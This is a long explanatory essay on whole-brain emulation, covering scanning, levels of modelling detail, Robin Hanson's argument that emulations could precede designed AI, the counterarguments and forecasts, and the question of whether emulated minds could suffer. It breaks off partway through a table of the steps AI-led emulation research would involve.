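# Whole-brain emulation as a route to human-level AI, and whether emulated minds could suffer

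## What whole-brain emulation is and what questions it raises

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the workings of one particular brain closely enough to think and act as that brain would. Science fiction usually calls the idea "uploading". Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain, and current models of worm and fly nervous systems reproduce only some of the animals' behaviours. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out the plan that later work still follows, which is to scan a brain's structure in detail and write software so faithful to the original that it behaves in essentially the same way.

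A brain consists largely of neurons, cells that signal to one another across junctions called synapses. Proponents of whole-brain emulation hope to reproduce thought without knowing how this signalling produces it. A scribe can copy a book in a language he cannot read, provided he gets every letter right. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a team could likewise reproduce a brain's intelligence from an inventory of its small parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. They think the team would still need to know which details matter, and enough about how the original brain behaves to test the copy.

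### From a preserved brain to a running model

The work falls into three steps: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model.

The brain must be preserved before it is scanned, because tissue moves while alive and decays after death. One method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, fixes the brain with chemicals and then stores it cold. According to Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie's *What are memories made of?* (2025), this preserves the wiring and probably keeps the proteins and fats in place, but all electrical activity stops and the differences in charge across cell membranes disappear. Technicians then cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one, usually with an electron microscope. From the images they can build a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses.

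This process destroys the brain. The only non-invasive candidate Sandberg and Bostrom found was magnetic resonance imaging. The drift of water molecules in living tissue limits its resolution to about 7.7 micrometres, some 150 times the width of the thinnest nerve fibres.

In the second step, software lines up the slices, removes noise, traces each neuron from one image to the next and identifies the synapses and cell types. It then has to estimate values such as how strongly each synapse acts and how readily each neuron fires. These are hard to estimate from the scan because an electron microscope shows shapes but very little chemistry. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats recordings from the living brain as a core requirement alongside the scan. Researchers would use the recordings first to set the values that anatomy doesn't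 determine and later to check the finished model against the real animal.

Neuroscientists seem to agree that recordings from the individual being emulated would help. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked 312 of them how likely it was that a perfectly preserved brain could, in theory, be used to build an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The median answer was 40% if the builders had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they also had recordings from that individual.

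The third step requires a body as well as a computer with enough memory, processing power and internal bandwidth. A brain receives light, sound and hormones and sends out speech and movement, so the model needs substitutes for eyes, glands and muscles. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a study of people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them, lists three options for an emulated person, which are a biological body or a robotic body in the physical world, or a virtual body in a virtual world.

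### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation from emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction. A simulation matches a system's outputs but may not reproduce the inner workings that produce them, while an emulation matches the outputs because it reproduces those workings at some chosen level of detail.

The difference between simulating and emulating a brain can be defined mathematically. A brain has state x(t) at time t and receives input I. A rule f determines its next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a function g determines its output, or behaviour, from its current state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. The model simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule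 as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

No model of a brain could pass this test if it were applied strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between the original and the copy grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept a weaker standard. Brains are noisy, yet people stay recognisably themselves, so the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation of a woman would then say things she might well have said, but it would not predict what she will say next Tuesday.

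Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a large language model (the kind of system behind today's chatbots) trained on one person's diary. The model could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory from wherever the brain had stored it, or report that it found none. The diary holds too little information to reconstruct the diarist's brain.

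A longer diary might not help. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a recording of a person's lifetime of experiences and actions would contain less than 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits. A brain has at least 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic strengths, and a model must also place each one correctly among some 10<sup>22</sup> possible connections.

A simulation as large as a human brain is not necessarily an emulation. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 project at Fudan University that ran 86 billion model neurons, as many as a human brain has, but extrapolated their wiring from an MRI scan instead of copying any person's connectome. A "digital twin brain" also differs from an emulation, which would develop independently once it was running. In The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick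 explains that such a twin represents a living individual and stays connected to that person's brain through fresh measurements.

### How much detail a model needs

A model of a brain can represent only its wiring or include detail down to single molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale of eleven levels from the neuroscientist John Fiala. Level 1 leaves out the brain's structure and represents only high-level information processing, as older AI programs did. The other ten levels fall roughly into four groups.

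| Group | What the model includes | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Connections between regions or groups of neurons, with their average activity | 2–3 |
| Electrical behaviour | When each neuron fires, the changing state of its synapses, then ion channels, currents and voltages | 4–5 |
| Chemistry | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules, then proteins and gene activity | 6–7 |
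| Molecules | The form and position of protein complexes, then single molecules, then quantum effects | 8–11 |

Near the top of the table, a modeller needs little computing power but has to understand a great deal about what brain regions do. Near the bottom, the physics is well known, but the computation becomes enormous, perhaps impossible.

Whole-brain emulation requires a level of detail below which a simulation can ignore what is happening in the brain. Physicists call this scale separation. An engineer can predict what a computer will do from its ones and zeros, without tracking the currents underneath, because small fluctuations in the currents do not change the ones and zeros. In turbulent water, however, the smallest eddies affect the largest, so a simulation cannot leave them out. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation is infeasible if brains resemble turbulence in this way.

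Nobody knows which level suffices. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the 2008 report, most participants favoured levels 4 to 6, which cover electrical behaviour and some chemistry. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would need parts of levels 8 and 9. The group was small and had a strong interest in the subject. In the larger 2025 survey, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found that 70.5% of respondents placed long-term memory mainly in connections and synaptic strengths rather than in molecular detail. Respondents did not agree on exactly what one would have to measure, and a majority ruled out only the atomic features of biomolecules and anything finer.

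Respondents split into two camps on the related question of how likely it is that at least some memories could be decoded from a well-preserved brain, with estimates clustering near 10% and near 75%. Fewer than one in eight of the scientists who received the survey answered it, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The survey also concerned memory, and a person's moods and drives might depend on different details of the brain.

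Zanichelli and colleagues also list how much detail an emulation needs as an unresolved question. It may need to include, for example, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) or neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how groups of neurons respond. They expect researchers to find the answer experimentally, by building models of small animals and seeing where the models fail.

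### Other routes to machine intelligence

Nearly all existing AI, including today's large language models, is designed AI, meaning that it is built from algorithms and training rather than from a scan of a particular brain. Asimov Press compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. A language model can finish a sentence as a person would, but its architecture is quite unlike a human brain's.

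Neuromorphic AI is designed using mechanisms learned from brains, without copying any one brain. Suppose researchers trying to emulate a mouse work out how its cortex learns from a single example, and an AI company builds that mechanism into an artificial network. The network would have none of the mouse's memories. Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results from emulation research to be useful for AI in this way, so work towards emulation could speed up this competing approach.

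The word "neuromorphic" also describes hardware, and an emulation running on neuromorphic hardware would still be an emulation. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving and reviving people, reports a view that an emulation might need such hardware because its components would have to interact causally in the same way as those of a biological brain.

### Where the idea came from

In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined people replacing their brains piece by piece with artificial parts, and Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956) describes a city whose computer stores its citizens' minds between lives. Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* brought the idea to general readers in 1988, and a year later Ralph Merkle wrote the first careful analysis, on what it would take to map a human brain's wiring with electron microscopes. In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson published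 the first study of how copyable minds would affect an economy. Hanson and Merkle both attended a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held on 26 and 27 May 2007. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom turned its discussions into their 2008 roadmap. The workshop covered only science and engineering, deliberately leaving out social consequences, ethics and the philosophy of mind.

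### Two disputes

Much of the argument since has been about what the workshop left aside. One dispute is over whether emulation could produce human-level machine intelligence before designed AI does, and what would follow if it did. Hanson expects an economy run by "ems", his word for emulated minds that work for a living. Whether an emulation feels anything hardly matters to this dispute. The relevant success criterion on Sandberg and Bostrom's list is only that the emulation can fill a social role, for example by doing every task of some ordinary human job. Timing matters much more, and the median neuroscientist in the 2025 survey gave even odds of a human emulation by about 2125, which would give designed AI about a century to reach human level first.

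The other dispute is over whether emulated minds could suffer, whether anyone could edit the suffering out of them, and how much of it mass copying could produce. Here an emulation must meet a separate and harder criterion, which is to have experiences of the same kind as the original brain. Functionalists, who hold that having a mind depends on how a system's states are causally organised, whatever it is made of, think a good enough copy would meet this criterion, but others disagree.

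Suffering is experience with strongly negative valence, where valence is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it. Barlassina, in *Valence*, gives happiness and elation as examples of pleasant experiences, and pain, fear and misery as examples of unpleasant ones. Philosophers disagree about what valence is. Carruthers, in *On Valence*, contrasts the theory that a bad feeling is a kind of command ("less of this!") with the one he prefers, that it represents something as bad for the creature. The definition of suffering given here fits either theory.

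Pain is therefore one kind of suffering among several. Body, Kaide and colleagues (2013), in *Not all suffering is pain*, interviewed 125 patients in a Manchester emergency department. Although 72% had some pain, only 29.6% said that pain was making them suffer, or 46.4% if complaints such as soreness and chest tightness are included. Emotional causes such as anxiety, fear or bereavement troubled 39.2%, and 14 patients with no pain at all said they were suffering. The interviews were brief and did not measure how bad the suffering was, so some of these patients may have been only worried. But the study does show that a pain score is a poor measure of what people mean by suffering.

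Some writers hold that suffering also depends on a person's understanding of their situation. *Suffering and dying well* discusses the physician Eric Cassell's view that suffering is distress at a threat to one's own person, which can involve grief, anger and despair. This definition is narrower than one based on strongly negative valence, and it might exclude a mouse in agony. On either account, an emulation with no tissue to injure could still suffer, for example by missing its family or dreading deletion.

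The order in which the technologies arrive connects the two disputes. If emulations come before designed AI, the first human-level machines will be copies of creatures that suffer. While one has to ask whether a designed AI has any feelings at all, the original of an emulation certainly had them, so anyone who thinks the copy has none has to explain what the copying lost.

How much detail an emulation needs is still unsettled, and the answer affects both disputes. A model good enough to do accounts might leave out some of the chemistry behind mood, so the first emulations to earn money could differ emotionally from the people they were copied from, in ways nobody planned.

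Whether emulated minds could suffer would still matter if designed AI reached human level first. In the 2008 roadmap, emulations of insects, mice and larger mammals come before human ones, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that clinicians want emulations for testing psychiatric treatments. A useful test of an antidepressant may well need an emulated animal that is depressed, in whatever sense applies to it.

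## The case that emulation comes before designed AI

The case for emulation coming first starts from the claim that writing a mind from scratch is one of the hardest design tasks people will ever attempt. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, called this his impression after nine years in AI research, and noted that many AI researchers disagreed. If he was right, computers would match the brain's processing power well before anyone knew how to program them to think as well as a person. Copying a brain would let people use that hardware before they knew how to design a mind.

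### Copying software without understanding it

Hanson compares emulation to rescuing an old program from an obsolete computer. One way is to watch the program run, guess how it works, and write a new program based on that guess. The other is to write an emulator, which makes a new computer behave like the old one, and then run the old program on it unchanged. Writing the emulator requires knowing what the old computer does with each instruction, but not knowing anything about the program. Designed AI resembles the first approach. In John Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson describes an em as the second, with the software in one person's brain moved to new hardware.

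The 1994 essay calls this "porting" and says you can port software you don't understand only if you understand the language it was written in. For a brain, that language is the behaviour of small units such as synapses, neurons or clusters of neurons. Researchers would need a good enough model of how each unit changes state as it interacts with its neighbours, but they could then copy a whole brain without understanding its larger organisation.

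Hanson gives two reasons to think that good enough models of the units exist. Ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, so a small piece of brain has a limited number of states and responds only to what reaches it. Brain states are also stable against small disturbances, so a model can get minor details wrong and still behave like the original. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that non-local effects of quantum gravity matter in the brain, which would undercut the first reason, but Hanson finds this extremely unlikely. He concedes that the models may be hard to find.

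Computers are unusually easy to emulate, though, because engineers document what each instruction does. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that an emulator can reproduce the result of a calculation without copying every step, whereas reproducing an effect from an analogue video device may take a detailed simulation of its electronics. Neurons may also need to be simulated in detail.

### Hanson's survey of AI researchers

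The emulator comparison shows how emulation could come first, but not how slow progress in designed AI will be. To estimate that, Hanson relied on an informal survey, which he began in 2012 in the post *AI Progress Estimate*, after a conference on probability in AI. He guessed that his old field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues who had worked in it for as long roughly agreed. Over the next five years, he asked other researchers he met the same question and added their answers to the post. He asked them to judge their field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because with hindsight one can always define an area in which progress was great.

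The last column of this table, which is not from Hanson, assumes a constant pace, so a field that covered a share *s* of the distance in twenty years needs another 20 × (1 − *s*)/*s* years.

| Respondent | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and colleagues, 2012 | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
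| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Language | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Timothy Meese, 2014 | Early vision in humans | 5% | Slower | 380 |
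| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| Margaret Boden, 2015 | No particular field | 5% | Not given | 380 |
| David Kelley, 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in last 2–3 years | 380 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster in last 5 years | 180 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster in last 5 years | 380 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can follow | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

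At 5–10% of the way every twenty years, designed AI would take 200 to 400 years in total to reach human level. The post concludes more loosely that there is probably at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries. Hanson gives the figure of two to four centuries in a talk on his 2016 book, *The Age of Em*. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Robin Hanson* page dates the talk to April 2017. According to the book's website, cheap ems should arrive "within perhaps a century". On these figures, emulation would arrive at least a hundred years before designed AI.

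That lead is quite fragile. A field that covers more than a sixth of the distance in twenty years will cover the rest within a century at the same pace, and Cardie's estimate for language is already above a sixth. Acceleration makes an even bigger difference. If a field covered 5% in its first twenty years and then doubled its pace every twenty years, it would need about 70 more years, compared with 380 at a constant pace.

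AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reports in its summary *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) that only one early respondent had seen progress in their field accelerate. But all three who answered between July 2015 and July 2016 said their fields had recently sped up. In the group's *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, which includes later answers, 44% of respondents reported acceleration.

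Respondents also seem to have meant different things by "human level". Faltings and Kautz both said that constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable) had reached or passed human level twenty years earlier, but Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, said her field had come 10% of the way. It is also unclear which fields have to reach human level. If all of them do, the date depends on the slowest, and robotic grasping alone would take some two thousand years. But a machine could do a great deal of paid work without being good at grasping objects.

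AI Impacts applied the same extrapolation to a 2016 survey of AI experts and estimated that human-level AI was 36 years away. Answers from people with at least twenty years in their subfield implied 142 years, which is closer to Hanson's result but still well short of two centuries. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noted that researchers who name a date directly tend to put human-level AI thirty or forty years off, even though most subfields have apparently moved only 5 or 10% in twenty years. One explanation she offers is that Hanson's small sample happened to include slow subfields or researchers who are hard to impress. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016) calls slow progress in designed AI one of the book's most important assumptions. It also reports the blogger Scott Alexander's complaint that Hanson rejected surveys with validated methods in favour of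 his own informal one.

Hanson's question has the advantage of asking researchers about progress they have seen over twenty years in their field, rather than about when human-level AI will arrive, which nobody has seen. Hanson is also sceptical that someone will find a grand theory that makes everything easier. His argument is weakest in assuming that the past pace will stay constant. Designed AI has advanced much faster since researchers gave these answers, and by autumn 2024 forecasters on Metaculus gave Hanson a 1% chance of winning a bet that GPT models would earn under $1 billion from customers before 2025.

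### The premises of the 2008 roadmap

Even if designed AI were slow to develop, emulation would have to be feasible to come first. Sandberg and Bostrom argue in their roadmap that it is feasible. They do not claim that it will come first, and they name AI as a technology that might overtake it. Their case rests mainly on three premises: that some level of detail between atoms and whole brain regions is enough, that researchers can understand the components at that level well enough to model them, and that the required technologies are extrapolations of existing ones. They also assume that a computer can in principle calculate whatever in brain activity affects behaviour. They think an emulation that only has to do a job requires no strong metaphysical assumption.

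Sandberg and Bostrom support the first premise with the example of a laser. Its atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, but physicists can accurately simulate how the beam's patterns of light grow and decay without representing the atoms. Brains are harder to simplify in this way. In an experiment the roadmap cites, stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, so a very small disturbance can sometimes spread until it changes behaviour. That is evidence against models that average over groups of neurons, but less of a problem for models of single neurons and synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the necessary detail might stop at the synapse, where a simple model of what a synapse does to signals could replace its detailed chemistry.

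If emulation requires a finer level of detail than hoped, it will need more computing power, and the roadmap estimates how much more. The table below gives the earliest years in which $1 million would buy enough processing power to emulate a human brain in real time, assuming computing keeps getting cheaper at its historical rate. One column is based on supercomputers and the other on commodity computers.

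| What the model includes | Supercomputer trend | Commodity trend |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons and changing synapses | 2019 | 2042 |
| Ion channels, currents and voltages | 2033 | 2068 |
| Small molecules | 2044 | 2087 |
| Proteins and gene activity | 2048 | 2093 |
| Single molecules | 2111 | 2201 |

If an emulation has to model proteins as well as voltages, the delay would therefore be 15 to 25 years, which fits within Hanson's century. Modeling single molecules would delay it by most or all of that century. However, the table covers only computing, and a model that includes proteins also needs a scan that measures them.

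The second premise, that researchers can model the components, had some support by 2008. Neuroscientists had built fairly realistic models of small circuits, such as the one that controls a lobster's stomach and the one that drives swimming in a lamprey. But although researchers had published the complete wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, in 1986, they still lacked detailed electrical recordings in 2008, probably because its neurons are so small and awkward to measure. Without such recordings, modellers have to guess many values, even for a nervous system this small.

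A cell model needs both forward dynamics, the rules by which a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds to seconds, and update rules, by which synapses and neurons change over minutes to weeks. Sandberg and Bostrom require a full human emulation to have the normal capacity for learning, and an em that could not form new memories would be of little use to most employers. So researchers would have to get both sets of rules right, and the update rules take longer to observe.

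One way to assess the third premise is to look at who has a reason to pay for each technology. Commercial demand drives progress in computers and simulated environments, and scientific research drives progress in microscopy and image processing. Hardly anyone outside emulation needs the rest, which includes handling huge numbers of tissue blocks, inferring what a synapse does from a picture of it, and identifying cell types automatically. Sandberg and Bostrom say these technologies are the hardest to forecast because few researchers work on them and funding is weak.

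The most reliable trend is in computing, but cheaper computing helps designed AI as well. To arrive first, emulation also needs rapid progress in its own specialised technologies, which have little trend to extrapolate. Sandberg and Bostrom make two points in emulation's favour. Work on each technology can begin before the others are finished, and emulation has a well-defined goal, whereas AI in 2008 had no clear measure of how far it was from success. Having a well-defined goal makes emulation easier to plan, but it could still be a long way off.

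### Whether neurons are easier to model than intelligence is to design

Emulation comes first only if modelling cells is much easier than working out how intelligence functions. Hanson's appeal to physics and stability is good evidence that adequate cell models exist. But the existence of brains is equally good evidence that some design for intelligence exists, and AI researchers cannot tell from this when they will find one. Hanson's case therefore requires a further reason to think that researchers will find the cell models before they find such a design.

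To arrive before designed AI, emulation has to work without first understanding how the brain processes information. Timothy Meese, a brain scientist who studies the first stages of human vision, estimated in Hanson's survey that his field had made 5% progress in twenty years, and said that progress was slowing. By Hanson's arithmetic, understanding even this part of the brain would take about four centuries, as long as the slower end of his range for designed AI.

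Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulation can come before designed AI, since copying a piece of cortex doesn't require knowing why it is built that way. Their example is the theory that the brain binds features into concepts by making groups of neurons oscillate together. If the theory is true, accurate models of the neurons will also oscillate together, even if nobody on the project knows the theory.

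They also describe how researchers could find out what to include without a theory of the whole brain. A team could model a small system such as the retina at several levels of detail and compare each version with the real tissue. If leaving out some of the chemistry made no difference to the results that mattered, the team could drop it. Later, the team could train an insect or a snail, scan it, and see whether the emulation still showed the trained response. This is an advantage over designing a mind from scratch, because researchers can check an emulation against the brain it copies.

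A team can find out that a model is wrong by checking it against a real brain, but may not learn how to fix it. A model may also have to be very accurate to be "good enough". Hanson himself expected models that got important details wrong, such as the way hormones regulate emotion, to go mad or attempt suicide. More money may not speed up progress, because the cell models depend on filling gaps in neuroscience. Sandberg and Bostrom expect large investors to arrive once emulation looks profitable, but they say that extra funding can expand scanning and computing much more easily than it can fill those gaps.

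The argument makes it plausible that emulation needs less theory than designed AI, but it gives much weaker grounds for thinking that emulation needs less time. Hanson's survey cannot strengthen those grounds, because he asked almost entirely about AI.

### What Hanson says now

Hanson has become less confident over the years. In 1994 he thought the scenario "rather likely" as such scenarios go. In the 2017 talk he said it was not obviously going to happen but was plausible enough to be worth considering. According to the summary of Hanson (2023), *What if Cheap Emulations?*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, the age of ems might begin in the next century.

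Hanson's most recent statement appears to be Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*, an interview from about 2026 in which he refers to his book as ten years old. He says that ems are "not obviously the first kind of AI we're going to get", but still sees a substantial chance that they will be the first to reach human level. He also mentions a probability of at least 1%, but this is his threshold for a future that deserves a book, not his estimate of the odds. In the last few years he has come to fear, and perhaps expect, that the world he described will arrive later than he had hoped. He still presents the scenario, including in a talk at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico, *The Age of EM* (2026).

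In the same interview he says ems are worth studying even if they don't come first, because he thinks their world is much easier to predict than the future of other AI. Ems would have human minds, and a great deal is known about how humans behave. Even now that language models exist, he finds it hard to say much about where AI will lead, because the range of possible systems is so vast.

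## The case that designed AI comes first

Most forecasters expect designed AI to reach human level before emulation does. By October 2025, 434 people had answered the Metaculus question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), and together they gave emulation a 1% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence.

Robin Hanson has bet Matthew Barnett that ems will come before "de novo AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence that isn't derived from a brain. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. Barnett asked forecasters about the bet in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. In autumn 2024, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning.

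Hanson has a separate, even-odds bet with Joshua Fox, to be settled when machines of human-level intelligence or better routinely control more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting each human brain as an equivalent amount of computing. If machines based on emulations control most of the machines' share, Fox pays Hanson whatever $3,000 invested in an S&P 500 fund at the time of the bet has grown to. Otherwise Hanson pays Fox. They will classify ambiguous cases by whether the AI is closer to an emulation of the specific cell connections in one human brain or to the general algorithms in AI journals at the time of the bet. The bet is void if these terms make little sense by then. Neuromorphic AI would probably count against Hanson, because it doesn't copy the connections in any particular person's brain.

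Forecasts this far ahead get very little correction from events, so the reasons behind them matter more than the percentages.

### Emulation research could yield AI first

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, warned that trying to emulate brains might produce neuromorphic AI instead. Emulation requires getting nearly everything about a brain right, but an AI company can profit from copying a single mechanism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated Hanson about the future of AI in 2008, likewise expects that anyone who understood brains well enough to emulate one could already have used that knowledge to build AI.

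*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more detailed version of this argument. It defines a partial brain emulation as anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, which could be as small as a very accurate long-term model of one neuron. Some features of a brain are much easier to measure and model than others, so researchers will be able to emulate parts of a brain long before they can emulate a whole one. AI companies have the staff and equipment to turn these parts into products, and they don't need the result to resemble a person. The post cites Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where a neuroscientist says the aim is to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

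The post's author thinks AI built this way would probably wipe out humanity and concludes that emulation research does harm unless it succeeds completely. One can reject that conclusion and still accept the argument about which technology arrives first.

One objection is that a team could copy a brain without learning anything useful to AI companies. *Whole brain emulation*, a page by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that the limit might be scanning and simulation capacity rather than scientific knowledge. This resembles Hanson's comparison of emulation to running an old program without understanding it. The post answers that a method for copying a whole brain would also copy a small piece of cortex, which an AI company could duplicate and train.

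Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks copying a brain without understanding it is impractical. In his comments on the net-harm post, he points out that even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 game *Pong* in real time by simulating a chip transistor by transistor. A brain team would need to find whatever in neurons corresponds to a chip's instructions, and if it published its findings, AI companies could use them. Still, knowing how cells respond is different from knowing how a brain thinks, and nobody knows whether a network of realistic cells would outperform the networks AI companies already have.

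Another way to avoid helping AI companies would be to emulate a brain without its update rules, the rules by which it learns. The emulation would behave like a person for perhaps half a minute but could not form new concepts or lasting memories. The post's author guesses that it would be about as useful as modern language models, which already exist.

Byrnes agrees that a project on course for a true human emulation would produce powerful AI capabilities along the way, but he makes an exception for connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. He thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that small studies have already revealed most of what a whole-brain map could show about it. The map would be more useful for studying innate drives, which he attributes to a few thousand unusual groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain. Researchers characterise about ten of these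 groups a year. He hopes that understanding them would help people build AI with kind motives. The post's author replies that his argument was never mainly about connectomics, since a wiring map alone would not produce an emulation.

The history of AI so far offers little support for large spillovers from neuroscience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo posted on LessWrong in 2026 under the name djbinder, classifies twenty major innovations in deep learning by how much they owed to neuroscience. Two of them, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks of 1989, owed it a lot. Five had a weak connection, and thirteen had none, including the transformer, which today's language models use. Djbinder wrote the memo with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. He says the ideas and most of the editing are his own, but Claude wrote most of the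 appendices, where this classification appears. The memo's estimates are informal.

The net-harm post accepts that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience, and explains that neuroscience isn't yet advanced enough to be worth borrowing from. That may be right, but the argument then depends on a stage of research that nobody has reached. And if designed AI reaches human level without help from brain research, the spillover won't affect which arrives first.

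### What trained networks have already done

In a 1994 essay, Hanson compared designing a mind by hand with copying a brain, but today's AI came from a different method. Developers start with a network whose connection strengths are random and show it text with the next word hidden. An algorithm then adjusts the strengths slightly to make the right word more likely, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers design the network and the learning procedure, but they don't write the resulting program and mostly can't explain how it works.

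Hanson may therefore have been right that designing a mind by hand is extremely hard and that nobody should expect a grand theory of intelligence. But these obstacles do little to slow a method that needs neither such a theory nor a brain scan.

Hanson's bet with Fox also relied on his argument that it is very expensive to rebuild a complex adapted system, such as a bacterium, a city, a language or a legal code, from scratch. The world economy has adapted in great detail to human minds, so he expects new minds that inherit those details to have a strong advantage. This is a good argument, but it no longer clearly favours emulation, because language models inherit a great deal from human writing, and text is much easier to collect than brain scans. It is harder for them to inherit what people rarely write down, such as how to fold a shirt or handle an awkward customer.

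AI systems have improved quickly on measured tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR estimated a length of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

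*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quotes one critic, Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University's Stern business school, who says it is "impossible to draw meaningful conclusions" from METR's benchmark. His criticism is a good reason not to use the trend line to predict a date for human-level AI, especially as the tasks are mostly about software. But Hanson's case requires progress to be slow, and the benchmark would need very large flaws to make slow progress look like a rise from minutes to hours in about three years.

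Some forecasters still expect a long wait. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a debate between Matthew Barnett, Hanson's opponent in the bet, and Ege Erdil, both of the research group Epoch AI. Each predicted when American economic growth would exceed 5% a year, presumably because of widespread AGI, and Erdil's date is about twenty years later than Barnett's. Erdil points to slow progress in common sense, independent action and routine physical work, and thinks the long time evolution took to develop such abilities is a sign of how complex they are. In Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, forecasters expect overall US employment to fall by only about 3% by 2035, which also suggests gradual change.

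If designed AI arrives late, emulation could still come first, but only if it arrives early. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Anders Sandberg's median estimate for emulation as 2064. As of October 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207. The LessWrong memo quotes an optimistic estimate that Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 state-of-the-field report, gave in an article for Asimov Press.

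| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett | US growth above 5% a year | 2035–2040 |
| Schons | First human brain emulation, on optimistic assumptions | Late 2040s, possibly 20–50 years later |
| Erdil | US growth above 5% a year | 2055–2060 |
| Sandberg | Emulation technology first available | 2064 |
| Metaculus | First full human emulation | 2073 |
| Median neuroscientist, 2025 | Even odds of a human emulation | About 2125 |

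The memo claims that the dates people give for AGI and for emulation overlap little. The table shows some overlap, since Schons's date for emulation falls before Erdil's for AGI. But Schons's date assumes things go well, and the memo's author thinks Schons means a brain that isn't copied from any particular person and can't learn because its synapses are fixed. Erdil's date is also for economy-wide growth, which AI might take years to affect after reaching human level.

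### If AI does the research

If designed AI reaches human level first, it could then work on emulation, so its lead might be short. The memo estimates the length of that lead from the steps that would still take time if AI did all the thinking.

Software work would mostly cease to be a bottleneck. When experts corrected an automated map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, they spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. By the memo's calculation, a whole brain at that rate would take about 300 billion hours, which capable AI could reduce to almost nothing. But AI can't make cells mature faster than their biology allows, and the memo's steps have to happen largely in sequence:

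| Step | What it involves | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the update rules | Growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and measuring how they change, in two to four batches | 3–12 |
| Testing on a mouse | Scanning a mouse brain, running the model and comparing its behaviour with the animal's, probably more than once | 2–4 |
| Scanning a person | Preparing, staining and imaging the brain, then reconstructing it | 2–4 |

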